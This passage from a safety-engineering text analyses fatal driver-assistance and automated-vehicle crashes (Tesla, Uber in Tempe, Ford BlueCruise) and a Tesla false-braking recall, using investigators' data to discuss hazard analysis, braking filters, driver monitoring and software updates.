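The hazardous behaviour was unintended acceleration combined with a failure to brake. The system correctly detected that there was no longer a vehicle to follow, but it did not detect the attenuator, so the cruise control accelerated as if the road were empty and AEB did not activate. In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance systems to detect such an object.

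The car accelerated at an average of 1.3 m/s², close to the 1 m/s² that Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume for a car that has lost sight of an obstacle. It was about 90 metres from the attenuator when it began to accelerate, and at that point it could have stopped in 48 metres by braking at 8 m/s². Full braking would have prevented the collision if it had started at least about 1.8 seconds before impact.

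A guide-word analysis would have listed both behaviours, and the STPA constraint against accelerating after losing track of a vehicle applies to this case. But the constraint alone would not have prevented the crash, because at a steady 62 mph the car would still have hit the attenuator, though with 23 per cent less kinetic energy. An analyst who studied speed control by itself would also have assumed that the car was in a lane, but the steering had taken it out of its lane. The driver, who was the remaining safeguard, was playing a game on a phone.

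### Tempe: a pedestrian without a history

Five days earlier, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. NTSB's 2019 report on the crash shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her, but its software misinterpreted what it detected.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
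|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other object | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It could not detect movement from a single position, so it treated her as a stationary object beside the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

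Uber had also programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second after the software recognised a danger, so that it could check the hazard and avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The car did not alert the operator during that second, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

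At the start of that second, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at about 43 mph. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. Reacting to her movement a second or two earlier would have avoided the collision.

The hazardous behaviour was late braking. Counting missed detections would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because the errors were in the prediction. STEAM can also describe prediction errors, but an engineer has to choose the right component to measure. Analysing the design on paper could have revealed the one-second delay much more easily, because "late" is a standard guide word and the delay was part of the design.

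Volvo's AEB could have been a backup, but Uber switched it off whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with AEB working. AEB prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Two Fords and three stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. On mapped motorways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, though they must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart, and three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

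In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 75 mph struck a Honda in the middle lane of a straight, lit road. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections saved nothing, possibly because the impact cut its power, so nobody can reconstruct the sequence of errors.

In Philadelphia, the same type of module saved data from the last two seconds before the Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. The table shows the vehicle that the combined camera and radar data placed ahead of the Ford, alongside the Elantra's distance, calculated from the Ford's speed.

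| Time before impact | Vehicle reported ahead | Distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 64 and 57 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 51 to 19 m |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 13 m |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 6 m |

The moving vehicle was probably a car whose driver had just swerved around the Elantra. The Elantra is missing from eight of the ten samples. In the other two, the system's confidence in the detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB required 5. The NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar, because the camera had not detected a threat.

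From 71 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 63 metres to stop. To stop in time, AEB would have had to brake at full force from the moment the recording begins. By the time the Elantra appeared in the data, full braking could have reduced the impact speed by only about 9 mph. The recording does not show whether the sensors had detected the Elantra earlier, or how long the swerving car had hidden it.

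Even with better detection, the cruise control might not have braked, because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. Both cars were travelling well above either speed. Ford explained that at long range the sensors can mistake signs, bridges and other fixed objects for stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for them would endanger surrounding traffic.

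### Safeguards that relied on one another

Ford had chosen not to have its cruise control brake for these cars, so it knew about this limitation without a hazard analysis. Analysis was needed to determine whether the other safeguards could compensate for the lack of braking.

Ford told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems with cameras and radar to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. Yet hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, and drivers can switch AEB off while using BlueCruise. On a dark motorway above 65 mph, avoiding a stopped car was therefore mostly up to the driver. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

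The system used a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road, and issued an alert after five seconds of looking away. At 75 mph, a car covers 167 metres in that time. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds could restart the count. The system classified the driver in the San Antonio crash as attentive, although in the last five seconds before the crash the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of at most 0.4 seconds in between.

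Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring test requires a warning when a driver looks away from the road for a total of ten seconds, over several glances, within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A still image shows what looks like a phone in the driver's hand, near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB recreated this position in another Mach-E, and the system consistently classified a person looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver had also been drinking and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford's optional speed assistance could have limited the excess to 20 mph, but BlueCruise did not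 require it.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The contributing factors it listed were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed assistance with BlueCruise in Philadelphia. An STPA that included the driver, the monitoring camera, AEB and cruise control in one control structure could have shown that both crashes shared a weakness, which is that the car may fail to respond to a stopped vehicle at the same time as the monitoring system fails to detect that the driver is not looking.

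FMVSS 127 only partly addresses the circumstances of these crashes, although NTSB concludes that it addresses them. Its vehicle tests take place in daylight, and at the speeds in these crashes it requires AEB to brake but doesn't specify how much. NTSB calculates that a car at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if AEB braked as early as it must to stop from 62 mph. The lower speed would make a large difference to the people in the cars, but no rule requires carmakers to achieve it.

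### Where the BlueCruise inquiry stands

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The inquiry covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash across these and some 2.4 million other Ford and Lincoln vehicles with similar systems. In six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, the car ran into a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many of the other reports describe cruise control that failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, forcing the driver or AEB to brake hard.

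NHTSA considers the limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night to be apparent factors in the collisions. It is also examining whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds those limits (controllability). In June 2025 it sent Ford more questions in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). Ford answered in August and later amended some answers. Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending when NTSB announced its findings in March 2026. The engineering analysis still appears to be open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall as a result.

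### Recall 21V-846: false braking from an update

In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta software to owners who were testing it on public roads. Within a day, some owners reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars under recall number 21V-846.

Tesla told NHTSA that the update had introduced a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer, which could occur when the car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks that process video then ran less regularly than they should, and sometimes gave a negative speed for another vehicle, as if it were moving towards the car.

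Such an error can make ordinary traffic look like an emergency. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one 30 metres behind the other. The gap is constant, so there is no danger. If the software reports that the car in front is moving backwards at 5 m/s, the closing speed appears to be 35 m/s and a collision seems less than 0.9 seconds away.

The hazardous behaviour was false braking, which every guide-word analysis of AEB lists. A malfunction caused it, so it is a functional safety problem, unlike Ford's decision to ignore stationary vehicles. Communication faults are also among the most common causes in published STPAs. An analyst could therefore have foreseen this kind of fault, but probably only a test of the new software on a car waking from standby would have revealed this particular one.

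Tesla switched off collision warnings and AEB on some affected cars, judging that safer than letting them brake at random, and returned others to earlier software. It released a corrected version within days and knew of no crashes or injuries.

### What the cases have in common

Stationary obstacles approached at high speed are the most persistent problem. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* also covers a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a partly automated car struck a trailer crossing the road, much as another had in Williston, Florida, in 2016. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, the driver-assistance software that supplied Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers. The investigation covers five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's (2026) *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over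 5 crashes that killed 3*.

Limited detection range is part of the difficulty. The Philadelphia module reports vehicles up to 150 metres ahead, and a car at 75 mph that begins to brake at that distance must decelerate at 3.7 m/s² to stop in time, which is much harder than the gentle braking in the stopped-car example. Radar adds to the difficulty because it measures movement well but returns many echoes from fixed objects, so designers have reason to distrust a stationary echo.

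Automated systems can discount a stationary object less if they have previously detected it moving. Ford's cruise control classifies a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so it can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt in front of it. But if the tracker lost a slowing vehicle and picked it up again after it had stopped, the vehicle could seem never to have moved, and the cruise control might not respond to it. In the Tempe crash, too, the software had the positions it needed but did not link them over time.

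Ford's speed threshold, the confidence level that AEB requires and Uber's one-second delay all served to prevent false braking. Each also suppressed or delayed braking for a real obstacle, and relied on a person to compensate. Designers cannot simply remove these filters, because false braking is also dangerous, as the Tesla recall and the Honda crashes show. But they can treat each filter as a separate cause of missed or late braking, and calculate how much stopping distance it uses up. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during Uber's one-second delay.

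Some features also affected the safety of others. Tesla's steering feature took the car to a place where its speed control had no suitable response, and Uber's automated system disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for its errors. Analysing each feature separately would have missed both problems, which supports Zhong and colleagues' advice to analyse together any features that share the brakes.

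### Updates and finished analyses

After a software update, a safety analysis's list of hazardous behaviours and its limit on braking interruptions stay the same as long as the car brakes and accelerates as before. Error rates measured on the old version may not hold for the new one. If engineers had driven 6 million kilometres without false braking before Tesla's update, that result would have applied only to the old version.

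Repeating such a test for every release would be slow for a small test fleet. The 11,704 cars in the recall could cover the distance in ten days at 50 kilometres a day each, but their owners would bear the risk. Replaying recorded drives through the new software is faster and would catch many errors in a retrained detector, but it could easily miss a fault that depends on how the car's computer wakes up. Engineers therefore have to work out what an update could affect, including timing and communication, before deciding which earlier evidence is still valid.

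Replay works better for checking a specific correction. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed how its software tracked objects and removed the one-second delay. When it ran the new version on the data from the crash, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the changes worked for that encounter, but they could still have caused new problems elsewhere.

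Updates can also make an investigation's findings outdated. Both Fords were running BlueCruise 1.0. Ford has since reached version 1.4, so NTSB's account of the sensors and driver monitoring may no longer describe a new car.

### From one crash to a crash rate

A reconstructed crash proves that a particular sequence of events can cause a crash, which analysts can only hypothesize from a hazard analysis. It can also reveal details they would struggle to guess, such as the system changing its classification of a pedestrian several times in five seconds. It does not show how often the same sequence leads to a crash, or how often the car handles the same situation well.

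Drivers covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in five years, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The two fatal crashes amount to one per 500 million miles, but this rate is nearly useless for judging the hazard because all of those miles were on selected motorways, and most involved no stationary vehicle in the way. A more relevant rate would divide the crashes by the number of times a car approached a stopped vehicle above the speed threshold, but nobody has published that number.

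The number of crashes is uncertain too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB. Its routine data transmissions do not include airbag deployment. NTSB concludes that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably incomplete and recommends that cars with partial automation automatically notify their manufacturers of serious crashes.

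It also wants NHTSA to require these cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and which faults it registered. That would help investigators establish who or what was in control. To reconstruct an error pattern like the one in Philadelphia, they would also need a record of what the system detected throughout the approach. At 72 mph, a two-second recording covers only the last 64 metres.
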